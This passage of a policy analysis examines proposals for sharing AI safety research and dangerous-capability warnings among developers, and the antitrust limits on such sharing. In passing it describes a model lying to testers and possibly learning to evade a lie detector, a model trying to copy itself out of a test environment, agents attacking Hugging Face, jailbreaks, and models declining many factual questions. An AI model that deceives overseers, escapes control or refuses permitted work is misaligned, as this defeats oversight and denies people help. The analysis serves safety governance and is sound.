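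Insurers can also make safety worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites critics who have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging those customers to tick boxes or hide information. The paper, written by someone who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that a specialised insurer covering the major developers is unlikely to emerge unless the government requires insurance for catastrophic risks.

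Industry safety efforts often begin **after a disaster**. The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the US Navy created a strict safety system for submarines within two months of losing the *Thresher* in 1963. Frazier says American insurers set up their crash-test institute only after the dangers of cars had become obvious.

A disaster shows people what to prevent and makes it harder to refuse to help. Mengesha argues that AI governance cannot wait for one, because the harm could be too severe and arrive too quickly for institutions to learn by doing. He also points out that AI harms lack clear categories, whereas the nuclear industry has a standard scale for incidents. But smaller shocks may help. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down.

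### Why surviving bodies are a biased sample

People looking for models tend to study bodies that lasted, which can make a common feature look like a cause of success. Suppose industries set up 100 safety-sharing bodies, and 80 of them promise confidentiality. If confidentiality makes no difference and a quarter of each kind survive, 20 of the 25 survivors, or 80%, will have promised it. A researcher who studied only the survivors might conclude that confidentiality had helped.

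*Changing Business as Usual* describes two voluntary schemes that failed. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had failed to foresee the damage from falling house prices. American electricity companies persuaded the government to rely on their voluntary plan for managing coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

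In both cases, the regulator had reduced its oversight. INPO has always worked alongside a regulator that can close a plant, and the oil spill commission concluded that self-policing can only supplement government oversight. The lesson is plausible, but two failures and one success cannot establish it. A Lawfare article nevertheless proposes government-supervised self-regulation for AI, modeled on a system that American finance has used for almost a century.

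It is also hard to tell how much each condition mattered, because several were present at once. The Three Mile Island accident frightened the nuclear industry and led to a stricter regulator and INPO within a few years, and the operators already shared liability for accidents.

The comparison between the four systems is uneven. The Biosafety Clearing-House seems to have the worst record partly because its secretariat can count what is missing, while nobody has a list of the mistakes pilots didn't report or the attacks banks didn't disclose.

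## Designs for an international clearing-house for AI research

Nobody appears to have published a proposal under the exact name "international clearing-house for AI research", but several proposals contain parts of the idea. The closest in name is the *International Artificial Intelligence Clearinghouse*, a plan by the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) for a voluntary network of experts and regulators. They would work on enforcing data protection, consumer and competition law in digital markets, which has little to do with exchanging research between AI companies.

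### Ethics Nexus

Albert's April 2025 white paper, *Ethics Nexus*, is the closest in substance to an international clearing-house. It proposes a charity that would collect safety research from rival developers, combine it and pass it on to members. Albert appeals to the companies' self-interest, arguing that a catastrophe at one would bring strict rules for all of them, and that companies working in secret waste money repeating each other's research.

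The charity would sort research into four tiers, each meant for one class of member.

| Tier | Who may read it | Class of member | What the class contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Observers, such as regulators and the public | Nothing |
| Discreet | Chosen groups of members | Trusted members: university and independent research groups | Theory and expertise |
| Hidden | Vetted members, under strict conditions | Strategic members: smaller AI companies and safety organisations | Some research |
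| Protected | Very few members | Core members: mostly frontier developers | Substantial original research |

The tiers would be only guidelines, because contributors would decide who sees their work. The charity could move a paper to a stricter tier if it thought the paper dangerous, but it would need the author's consent to move one to a looser tier. A contributor could keep a finding to itself for 6 to 18 months before sharing it more widely, and could submit it anonymously.

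Albert thinks tiers make free-riding less of a concern, since a member that stops contributing would drop a tier or lose its membership. This protects frontier developers from outsiders who give nothing, but less well from each other, because a core member can submit second-rate work and still read its rivals' best.

Ethics Nexus would start with fewer than ten employees and recruit five to ten members for the lower tiers in its first year. By the second year it would have 20 members across all tiers and would have cut duplicated safety research by 30%. Albert planned to begin with small research institutes and reach the frontier companies through their introductions. There is no public sign that the charity ever opened or recruited a member. That is weak evidence against the design, since the charity may just have lacked money or contacts.

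### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more detailed plan, for sharing warnings rather than research. It proposes a US government office that would receive evidence of dangerous abilities in AI models and send it to whoever could respond. These abilities include helping amateurs make biological weapons, attacking computer systems and evading human control. The paper calls them dual-use because defenders can sometimes use them too.

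People who find a dangerous ability in an AI model would report it to a coordinator. They might work for the developer, an outside evaluator, a university or the government. The coordinator would sort the reports and alert "defenders", including government agencies, other AI companies and specialised businesses such as makers of synthetic DNA. Each kind of danger would have its own lead agency. Some dangers, such as a model that acts on its own, have no obvious agency, so the coordinator would handle those itself.

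O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that becomes very good at breaking into critical infrastructure. Its developer notices partway through training and tells the coordinator, which passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. Officials confirm the result, and the developer tightens its security. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and repair weaknesses across the country. When a hostile state builds a similar model a year later, the state's attacks achieve very little.

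Part of this has since happened through Gold Eagle, the US government's clearing-house for software vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026), the Treasury manages Gold Eagle, which will use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws. The government built its reporting platform with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which O’Brien and colleagues had suggested could lead work on reporting standards.

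But Gold Eagle comes in late in the sequence of events that O'Brien and colleagues describe. It collects reports of software flaws, while their coordinator would collect evidence about what AI models can do. Companies take part voluntarily, as K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to make developers report. They hoped to strengthen a reporting rule from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

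Other parts of the scheme exist in altered form. The US AI Safety Institute, one of four possible homes for the coordinator, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its taskforce on national security testing included more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In 2025 the White House ordered an information sharing and analysis centre for AI security. In February 2026 a CISA official described it as the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026).

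O’Brien and colleagues had reservations about such a centre. They thought information this sensitive belonged in government, but industry usually runs these centres. They also feared that an office responsible for every kind of AI risk would receive too many reports to notice the urgent ones.

### What each design would clear

Lewis Ho and colleagues worried that the AI Safety Project, the joint laboratory they proposed in 2023, would draw safety researchers away from frontier developers, which need them to make their own models safe. They also expected developers to hesitate to give the laboratory access to their models. Nobody appears to have built a laboratory of this kind.

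A clearing-house would draw away far fewer people than a joint laboratory, which might need hundreds. The coordinator would employ 15 people and Ethics Nexus fewer than ten at first. But few people can judge the most advanced safety research, and most of them already work for the companies that would submit it.

Several other proposals would set up a central body for something other than safety methods. Mengesha's registry, proposed in March 2026, would hold plans for responding to a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit AI auditors and assign them to companies. In 2023, Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues suggested a Global AI Observatory to collect incident reports and basic facts about AI systems. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Suleyman,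 Cuéllar and colleagues including Dario Amodei and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, calls for a scientific panel to assess the evidence for governments.

| Design | What goes in | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Nexus | Safety research | Members, according to their tier |
| O’Brien and colleagues' coordinator | Evidence of dangerous abilities | Agencies and companies that can respond |
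| AI Safety Project | Money, researchers and computing power | Anyone who can use the resulting research |
| Mengesha's registry | Plans for a crisis | Other developers and governments |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearing-house | Companies' fees and requests for audits | Accredited auditors |
| Global AI Observatory | Incident reports and data on AI systems | Governments and the public |

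Of these, only Ethics Nexus would regularly pass one developer's private safety methods to another. The others need only material that is less valuable to a competitor, so they should be easier to start. But a crisis plan or an incident report cannot directly make a rival's model safer the way a new method can.

### Submitting a finding

A hypothetical example illustrates the difficulties of sharing methods. A clearing-house has four frontier developers and 16 smaller members. Company A, one of the frontier developers, invents a program that detects when a model is lying by reading its internal activity. In A's tests, it catches 90% of lies. A then discovers that rewarding a model for answers the detector does not flag also improves the model's reasoning, which cuts the cost of training by 10%. The finding is therefore both a safety method and a commercial advantage.

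A developer first has to decide how much to submit. Albert would let contributors describe a general approach and keep the details secret. O'Brien and colleagues would keep a model's architecture, training data, training techniques, and fine-tuning techniques out of reports altogether. Thieves might want this information, and defenders can usually do without it. A developer could warn the coordinator that its model lies to testers but leave out how it trained the model.

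The same rule would not work for a clearing-house for methods. A rival that learned only that lie detection was possible would still have to invent the detector, though knowing this might save some time. The more useful A's submission is, the more of its lead A gives up. A also has to write the method up for engineers who have never seen its systems.

A might therefore submit something else. Suppose another frontier developer, B, has four findings it could share, and membership is worth 6 units to B.

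| B's finding | Value to other members | Cost to B of sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| A set of test questions | 1 | 0.5 |
| A report on a failed experiment | 2 | 1 |
| A better safety filter | 3 | 2 |
| A new training method | 8 | 7 |

If the rules require two findings a year, B submits the test questions and the failed experiment. B loses 1.5, and the other members gain 3. If the rules instead require findings worth at least 6 in total, B adds the safety filter, which doubles the others' gain. But if the clearing-house raises the requirement to 8, B has to share the training method. B would lose more by doing that than it gains from membership, so it leaves and the others get nothing.

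Counting value works better than counting papers, but in this example the clearing-house does not obtain the best finding under any rule of either kind. Counting value also requires somebody to judge it. Albert suggests that members rate each other's contributions anonymously. Rivals could then mark down good work to make a competitor contribute more, and a company with a low rating would not know whom to challenge.

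Anonymous submission creates a security risk. If the clearing-house counts contributions, it must know who submitted what, so it can hide a contributor's name from other members but not from its own staff. Its records would then show which company had made which discoveries, which would make the records a target for theft.

### Checking that it works

Other members need to know whether the detector works before they rely on it. Albert warns that a frontier company might submit false research to mislead its competitors. An honest mistake could do as much damage, because a company that trusted a faulty detector might release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

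If each of the other 19 members spent two researcher-weeks testing the detector, they would use 38 in total. If the clearing-house instead tested it once, and more thoroughly, in four researcher-weeks, this would save 34 overall. With 100 findings a year, these tests would take 400 researcher-weeks, or almost nine full-time researchers. Ethics Nexus could not do this much testing with fewer than ten employees, who would also have to run its security, recruitment and administration.

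A could let the clearing-house run the detector without revealing how it works. The staff would give the detector answers that include known lies and count how many of the lies it caught. Albert wants checks like this, which verify quality without exposing details. But the test would have to use models whose internal activity the detector can read. If A supplied only its own model, the result would not show whether the detector worked on anyone else's.

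Researchers from rival companies might be the best reviewers because they know how the most advanced models behave. But they would see the method before its release and then return to work on competing products. If three of them spent a week on each of the 100 findings, their employers would lose 300 weeks of research time a year, the equivalent of six or seven people. Ho and colleagues raise a similar worry about drawing researchers away. The employers might recover some of this loss through what the reviewers learn.

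Outside evaluators would avoid this conflict if the contributor did not choose them. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists wants its clearing-house to assign auditors and to fund the system with fees from companies that opt in. AI laboratories have instead agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This arrangement gives auditors who hope to be hired again a reason to be lenient.

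More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outsiders who work inside AI companies to assess their risks. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control and no payment that depends on their findings. They also say frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators or do other significant business with them. Ethics Nexus would have difficulty meeting the condition on other business, because Albert hoped to raise money for it by selling technical services to members whose research it would also check.

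It is probably better for the clearing-house to pay for the test out of membership fees, even though all 20 members then share the cost, including those with no use for the detector. Charging A would make contributing less attractive, and A already gives up its lead by contributing.

Some findings are hard to check legally. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a model that can design an illegal drug. A researcher who made the drug to confirm that the design worked would commit a crime. A clearing-house that accepted such findings would need legal permission to run some tests or would have to leave those tests to government laboratories.

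### Screening for dual use

The clearing-house then has to decide whether sharing A's finding would do more harm than good. Albert sorts research by how much it reveals about a company's technology. Ethical frameworks reveal little, so Albert would make most of them public. Methods for interpreting a model's internal activity reveal more and would go into the public or discreet tier. Techniques for building alignment into a model reveal the most and would go into the hidden or protected tier.

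A's finding belongs in two of these categories because it is both a way of reading a model's internal activity and a training technique. A rule based on research topics would either expose A's commercial advantage or hide a useful safety tool from most members.

The clearing-house could instead share only part of the finding. Suppose giving a rival the full method would produce 4 units of safety benefit for the rival and cost A 3 units in lost sales. Letting the rival use the detector without learning how it works would produce 3 units of benefit and cost A only 0.5, which is three quarters of the benefit for a sixth of the cost.

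This arrangement moves some of the risk from A to the rival. To use a detector that runs on the clearing-house's computers, the rival would have to send in data about its model's internal activity. A sealed copy on the rival's computers would keep that data private, but the rival's engineers might take it apart and recover the method.

A company could also train its model until the detector stopped flagging it. The model might become more honest, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses. Members could agree not to use the detector in training, but A's discovery shows how much a company could gain by breaking that agreement. The clearing-house would find a breach hard to catch because it cannot watch its members train their models.

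A's researchers know the commercial value of their method best but have a reason to exaggerate the danger of sharing it. The clearing-house's staff would be more neutral but know less. Government experts may know about threats that the other two groups don't, though companies may fear what a regulator would do with the information. A panel with one person from each group could make the decision, and the contributor could keep the right to withdraw its submission.

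If the panel releases too much, A loses sales and the public faces greater danger from misuse or a faster race. If it releases too little, the companies with weaker safety teams go without the detector, and their customers and the public bear the risk. Albert's rule that the charity may only tighten an author's restrictions guards only against releasing too much.

Clear definitions would help the panel. O'Brien and colleagues heard from many experts that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. They warn that vague rules can lead companies to report too much, for fear of punishment, or too little, for fear that the law won't protect a report. Either would make it harder for the coordinator to find the reports that matter.

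### Releasing it in stages

The designs proposed by Albert and by O'Brien and colleagues would both delay wider release, but for different reasons. Albert's Ethics Nexus would hold a finding back so that its contributor could profit from it. The coordinator proposed by O'Brien and colleagues would withhold news of a dangerous ability from the public so that defenders could prepare, but would tell the defenders as early as possible.

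A lead time of 6 to 18 months is long in AI, where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If each rival has a 10% chance per month of inventing the detector independently, 47% of rivals would already have it after 6 months, and 85% after 18 months. With an 18-month lead time, the clearing-house would therefore deliver the finding to only 15% of the rivals it was meant to help.

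Albert gives rediscovery as one reason why secrets lose value over time. Another is that new kinds of model make old techniques obsolete. A contributor becomes more willing to share a secret as it loses value, but the finding may no longer protect anyone by the time other developers receive it. While those developers wait, the users of their models suffer most of the harm.

If the clearing-house has divided the finding, it can set a different delay for each part. Evidence that current models lie to their testers should go out almost at once. O'Brien and colleagues point to an American cybersecurity law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident. The detector could follow after a few weeks of checking. A could keep the training technique to itself for six months or longer, since rivals do not need it to test their models.

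Some findings would need an exception. If A found that the detector flagged dangerous lies in a product a rival was already selling, even a few weeks could be too long to wait. The clearing-house could warn the rival privately and show it the results without handing over the detector.

Lower tiers would receive less detail. University groups might get the test results and a description of the approach, and the public might get a summary. This would reduce leakage, but it would keep the method from independent researchers who might notice a flaw in it. The frontier developers would then rely on each other's judgement and on whatever checks the clearing-house had time to do.

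### More copies, more thieves

A central store of the industry's best safety research would attract spies and criminals. Albert proposes several layers of defence, including encryption, separate compartments for different kinds of research, and computers not connected to the internet. As a partial safeguard, O'Brien and colleagues advise the coordinator to collect only the information it needs to sort reports.

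The store is only part of the problem. Suppose every organisation that holds a finding has an independent 5% chance each year of losing it to theft.

| Who holds A's finding | Chance that someone steals it within a year |
|---|---|
| A alone | 5% |
| The four frontier developers | 19% |
| The four frontier developers and the clearing-house | 23% |
| All 20 members and the clearing-house | 66% |

The clearing-house itself adds only about 4 percentage points to the risk for the four developers. Most of the increase comes from the copies its members hold. Most of the added risk would therefore remain even if the clearing-house were perfectly secure, so members should have to meet a security standard, as well as contribute research, before they can read the most sensitive tier.

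A central store would be the best single target for thieves, because one successful theft could yield the findings of every contributor. The clearing-house could avoid this by keeping only an index and leaving each document with the company that wrote it. When one company wanted another's finding, the clearing-house would put the two in touch. A thief who broke into the clearing-house would get only a list of topics, which might still reveal who was working on what. However, the staff would find it much harder to check and combine research they did not hold.

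### Giving credit

A company that shares its research gives its rivals something valuable and may want something in return. In Ethics Nexus, better contributions would earn access to higher tiers and more seats on a members' council. These rewards are easy for the clearing-house to provide, but a company that already has full access gains nothing from being promoted again.

Payments would work at any level. If the 19 other members each paid $100,000 for the detector, A would receive $1.9 million. A 10% saving on training a large model could be worth far more, so the payment might persuade A to share the detector but probably not the training technique. The other members would also have to agree on a price before knowing how useful the detector would be to them.

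Public credit could help A recruit researchers and reassure customers. But it conflicts with anonymous submission, and rivals would learn from it that A was ahead, which can lead them to speed up in Ding's model of safety warnings. The clearing-house could record the date of A's submission privately and publish it once the lead time had ended. A would then get its credit late, when rivals could infer less from it about A's current position.

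The researchers who invented the detector might have built their careers on a published paper, and an 18-month delay gives somebody else time to publish first. A dated record would let them prove that they had the idea earlier. The clearing-house could also invite them to present their work to other members, though their employer might worry that this would help competitors recruit them.

### Who may join

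Frontier developers have the most to contribute and the most to lose, and Albert calls them the most challenging and most valuable members to attract. Starting with small institutes is easier but leaves the clearing-house without the research that would make a frontier developer want to join. The developers might do better to all join on a set date, each on condition that the others do too.

A clearing-house with only American members would leave out some of the competition. O'Brien and colleagues limit their scheme to American companies and American law, and name Britain and China as priorities for later work. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* considers a similar problem for a network of government bodies. It suggests that countries reluctant to admit the Chinese government could admit particular Chinese researchers, university centres or research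 organisations as associates or observers.

This could work for a clearing-house's lower tiers. A Chinese university could read test results and contribute its own without seeing A's training technique. But if one careless developer could endanger everyone, the developers need Chinese companies to have the detector too, and a university might be unable to provide it to them. Members could offer those companies the sealed detector without sharing the method, though the governments involved might not allow even that.

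### Who pays

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their coordinator would cost about $8 million a year. Its 15 employees would cost $6 million, technology $1.5 million, and outreach and training the rest. They expect it to receive 100 to 1,000 reports a year, so it would spend $8,000 to $80,000 on each.

That is enough to read a report and send it to the right agency, but it may not be enough to repeat an experiment on an advanced model, which also requires a lot of computing power. Even if a clearing-house for research cost ten times as much, $80 million would be a small sum for the largest AI companies. They are likely to care much more about what they could lose through leaks than about their fees.

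Who funds the clearing-house affects who controls it. Albert wanted to begin with grants from foundations, then add government grants and membership fees that rise with a company's size. To prevent capture, the charity would limit the share of its income from any one source or sector. The sector limit matters more, because with only a 20% limit on each donor, four frontier companies could still provide 80% of the income.

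Government money would reduce this dependence but might worry foreign members. Foundations are more neutral, but they can change their priorities, and a company may hesitate to hand its research to a body that could run out of money in two years. The clearing-house would need a rule about what happens to its files if it closes.

### Where it should be based

Ethics Nexus would be an American charity with offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to most of the companies it wanted to recruit. Albert argues that charitable status would make it neutral between competitors, but American courts and agencies could still demand its records, so it would not be neutral between countries. Every member would have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which might be hard to enforce in a foreign court.

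O'Brien and colleagues prefer a government office because it could handle secret information and work closely with national security agencies. It would need safeguards for companies, such as exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. They also suggest that officials say openly that they do not want to know how a company achieved a given capability. An office outside government could hire faster and might not need a new law, but it could not compel anyone to report.

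The choice of agency matters too. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies might worry less about reporting to the AI Safety Institute because it belonged to a non-regulatory agency. Companies also want legal protection before they discuss their failures candidly, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes for cyberattacks.

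A clearing-house created by treaty could have legal immunity, which would keep its files out of national courts, but governments might need years to negotiate the treaty. A foundation in a smaller country with no frontier developer would be quicker to set up and perhaps more acceptable to both American and Chinese members, though that country's government could still come under pressure from larger ones. Members could also begin with national offices that exchanged only their least sensitive findings.

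### How members vote

Albert would allocate seats on the members' council according to how much research each member contributes. If the four frontier developers contributed 80 of the 100 findings each year and the 16 smaller members contributed the other 20, the developers would have 80% of the seats. They could press for strict tiers that kept useful research from smaller competitors, and for a definition of safety research that suited their own products.

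Albert's design partly protects against this. The council would only advise, a separate board would make the final decisions, and leaders would serve limited terms. Representatives of the public interest would take part, and any expansion of the charity's mission would need more than a simple majority. But a board whose charity depends on four companies for most of its research might give way whenever one of them threatened to leave.

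Giving every member one vote would create the opposite problem, because the 16 smaller members could outvote the four developers and open the protected tier to everyone. The developers would foresee this and withhold any research that needed protection.

A rule that required a majority in both groups would prevent either from exploiting the other. At least three of the four developers and nine of the 16 smaller members would have to agree to any change in the tiers. But two developers could block a change that everyone else wanted. Members might therefore use this rule for the tiers and lead times, but let independent staff decide urgent cases such as a dangerous product already on sale.

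### What happens to members that cheat

Losing access is the main penalty a voluntary clearing-house can impose, and it works least well against the strongest member. Suppose member A contributes 20 findings a year, each worth 5 units to every other member, and receives 80 findings, each worth 1 unit to A. If the clearing-house expels A, A loses 80 units a year, but every other member loses 100. A knows this and may doubt that the others would vote to expel it. Moving A down a tier for a few months would be a more believable threat, because the others would lose less by carrying it out.

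Governments can impose penalties without burdening the other members. O'Brien and colleagues want sanctions for companies that fail to report or report inaccurately, and a way to check whether reports are complete. Such penalties, like any legal duty to share, would work better for the results of required tests than for inventions.

Sometimes only a company's own employees know that it has withheld a finding. When O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2024, employees and outside evaluators of AI companies had no whistleblower protection in the United States, and many had signed nondisclosure agreements. O'Brien and colleagues want the law to protect people who report a dangerous AI capability. Extending that protection to an employee who reveals an unshared safety method would be harder to justify, since the method may be a legitimate trade secret. However, a company that joined the clearing-house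 voluntarily could agree in its membership contract to let its researchers tell the clearing-house's staff in confidence when it had broken the rules.

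## How AI companies share safety findings now, and what competition law allows

Six American companies already run a small version of a clearing-house. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks of advanced AI.

### What the Frontier Model Forum exchanges

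The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that members share.

| Kind of information | Examples |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in models | Prompts that get around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks), tampered training data |
| Threats from attackers | Who might try to steal or manipulate models, and how |
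| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, hacking, acting without human control |

These are mostly warnings, so the Forum is more like O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator than like Ethics Nexus. A company usually loses little by sending a warning. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and hearing about it does not help a rival build a more capable model, so *r* is small in the earlier formula for when contributing is worthwhile. Reports of dangerous capabilities are an exception, because they can reveal how advanced the sender's models are.

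Members may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, which include improving their safeguards, safety tests and plans for handling incidents, and creating training data that fixes a known safety gap. Other members would find it hard to tell whether a company had also used the information to make its model more capable.

The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gives no figures and is judging its own programme. It now wants to include other frontier companies, explore exchanges with governments, and host safety tools for the wider industry. Hosting tools would bring it closer to a clearing-house for methods.

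The same paper, from May 2026, separates three activities that people often confuse.

| | When it happens | Who tells whom | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Continuously | Companies, researchers and governments tell each other | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event that meets set criteria | Usually a company tells an authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | As soon as someone identifies an incident | Depends on the incident | Containing the damage and recovering |

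Suppose a model tries to copy itself out of a test environment and the developer's monitoring stops it. Other developers would benefit from hearing about this near miss, but if telling them created a legal duty to report it to a regulator, the developer might tell nobody. The Forum therefore wants voluntary channels for near misses and compulsory reports only for events above a clear threshold. NASA's scheme for pilots is based on similar reasoning. The Forum's proposal also suits companies that want to tell regulators less.

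### Tests of a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Each gave the other access with some safeguards switched off, but neither had to hand over model weights or explain how it had trained its models.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to help with harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude in many of the tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more mistakes.

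A rival's tests can find problems that a developer did not think to look for. They also reveal little about how either company builds its models, so companies can agree to them more easily than to sharing methods. Even when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms of service, shortly before the results came out, it said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests. However, the public was already using all the tested models, so the tests came too late to influence their release.

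### A draft order that stalled

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to set up a standards body with federal oversight. The plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

According to a Chinese account of the same events, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, public opposition to new AI regulation from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, stopped the order. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

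The three companies' willingness to cooperate was therefore not enough. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has less reason than they do to want a slower race. Meta might reasonably have feared rules that its competitors helped write.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main subjects as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with auditors inside and outside each company, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

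Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord asks each company to check its own work more carefully. An auditor might find a flaw that other developers share, but those developers would not learn of it through audits and board oversight alone. The accord also does little about free-riding, because it gives companies no new reason to pay for research that mainly benefits others.

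### The planned standards body

After the draft order stalled, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with work on an AI standards body without the government. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks began before Amodei's September essay on pacing the frontier. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

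The proposed body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing AI models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It might also run tests itself. Some members of the working group think the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has too few resources to do all the testing that frontier models need, but they have not settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

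According to the latest reports, from late September, the body would launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. When the reports came out, the group was still considering candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, and had not yet approached some of them. The reports do not describe how the body would punish a company that broke its rules. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the industry, and a federal agency oversees it. A voluntary AI body without government backing would have much weaker penalties.

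One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation. This criticism has some force, but common standards could help a clearing-house by making different developers' test results comparable.

### Who is outside

The three arrangements have different members.

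| | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Planned standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Founders |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Probably not assessed at first |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | Undecided |
| Nvidia, SpaceXAI | No | Yes | Undecided |
| Chinese developers | No | No | No known plan |

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that the Forum also has no start-ups or smaller companies among its members. 李 reports that the standards body does not expect to assess many developers of open models at first, though it might if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have little say in standards that later bind them.

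The absence of Chinese companies matters most if the weakest developer determines everyone's safety. American companies mainly treat them as a threat and complain most about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but that distillation had helped cut the lead to 4 to 6 months. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3.

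A model's safeguards do not reliably carry over when another developer distils it. If that developer then publishes the new model's weights, anyone can remove whatever safeguards remain. American companies therefore have reason to keep Chinese developers from learning about their models, but also to want those developers to have good safety methods. None of the three arrangements helps Chinese developers get those methods.

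### Why sharing can break the law

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rivals may agree to do. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses.

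Companies can weaken competition just by exchanging information, even if they never mention prices. Suppose company B has 10 million subscribers who pay $20 a month. It plans to cut the price to $16 in March because it expects company A to release a better model then. A tells B that the model has failed a safety test and will not be ready until June. B keeps its price at $20 for three more months, and its customers pay 10 million × $4 × 3 = $120 million more than they would have.

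If company A's model fails a safety test, a clearing-house would want A to report it. Company B needs to know what went wrong so that it can check its own model for the same fault, but it does not need to know A's release date.

An agreement to slow down carries more legal risk than an exchange of information, because it leaves customers with older products for longer. Just Security warns that a plan to limit early access to new models could look like an agreement to restrict output, which can be automatically illegal. Even under the rule of reason, companies have trouble defending such an agreement on safety grounds. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the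 engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

A company that delays on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did in 2026, has made no agreement with anyone, but separate decisions can be hard to tell from a shared one. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California, arguing that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced what subscribers get for their money. Their case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

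The subscribers will need more evidence than similar statements. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have had to present facts that suggest an actual agreement, because rivals may behave alike for their own reasons. But a public statement can be an offer. Lawfare quotes an earlier Anthropic essay in which the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If a rival replied that it accepted, a court might see an agreement.

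### From low risk to high risk

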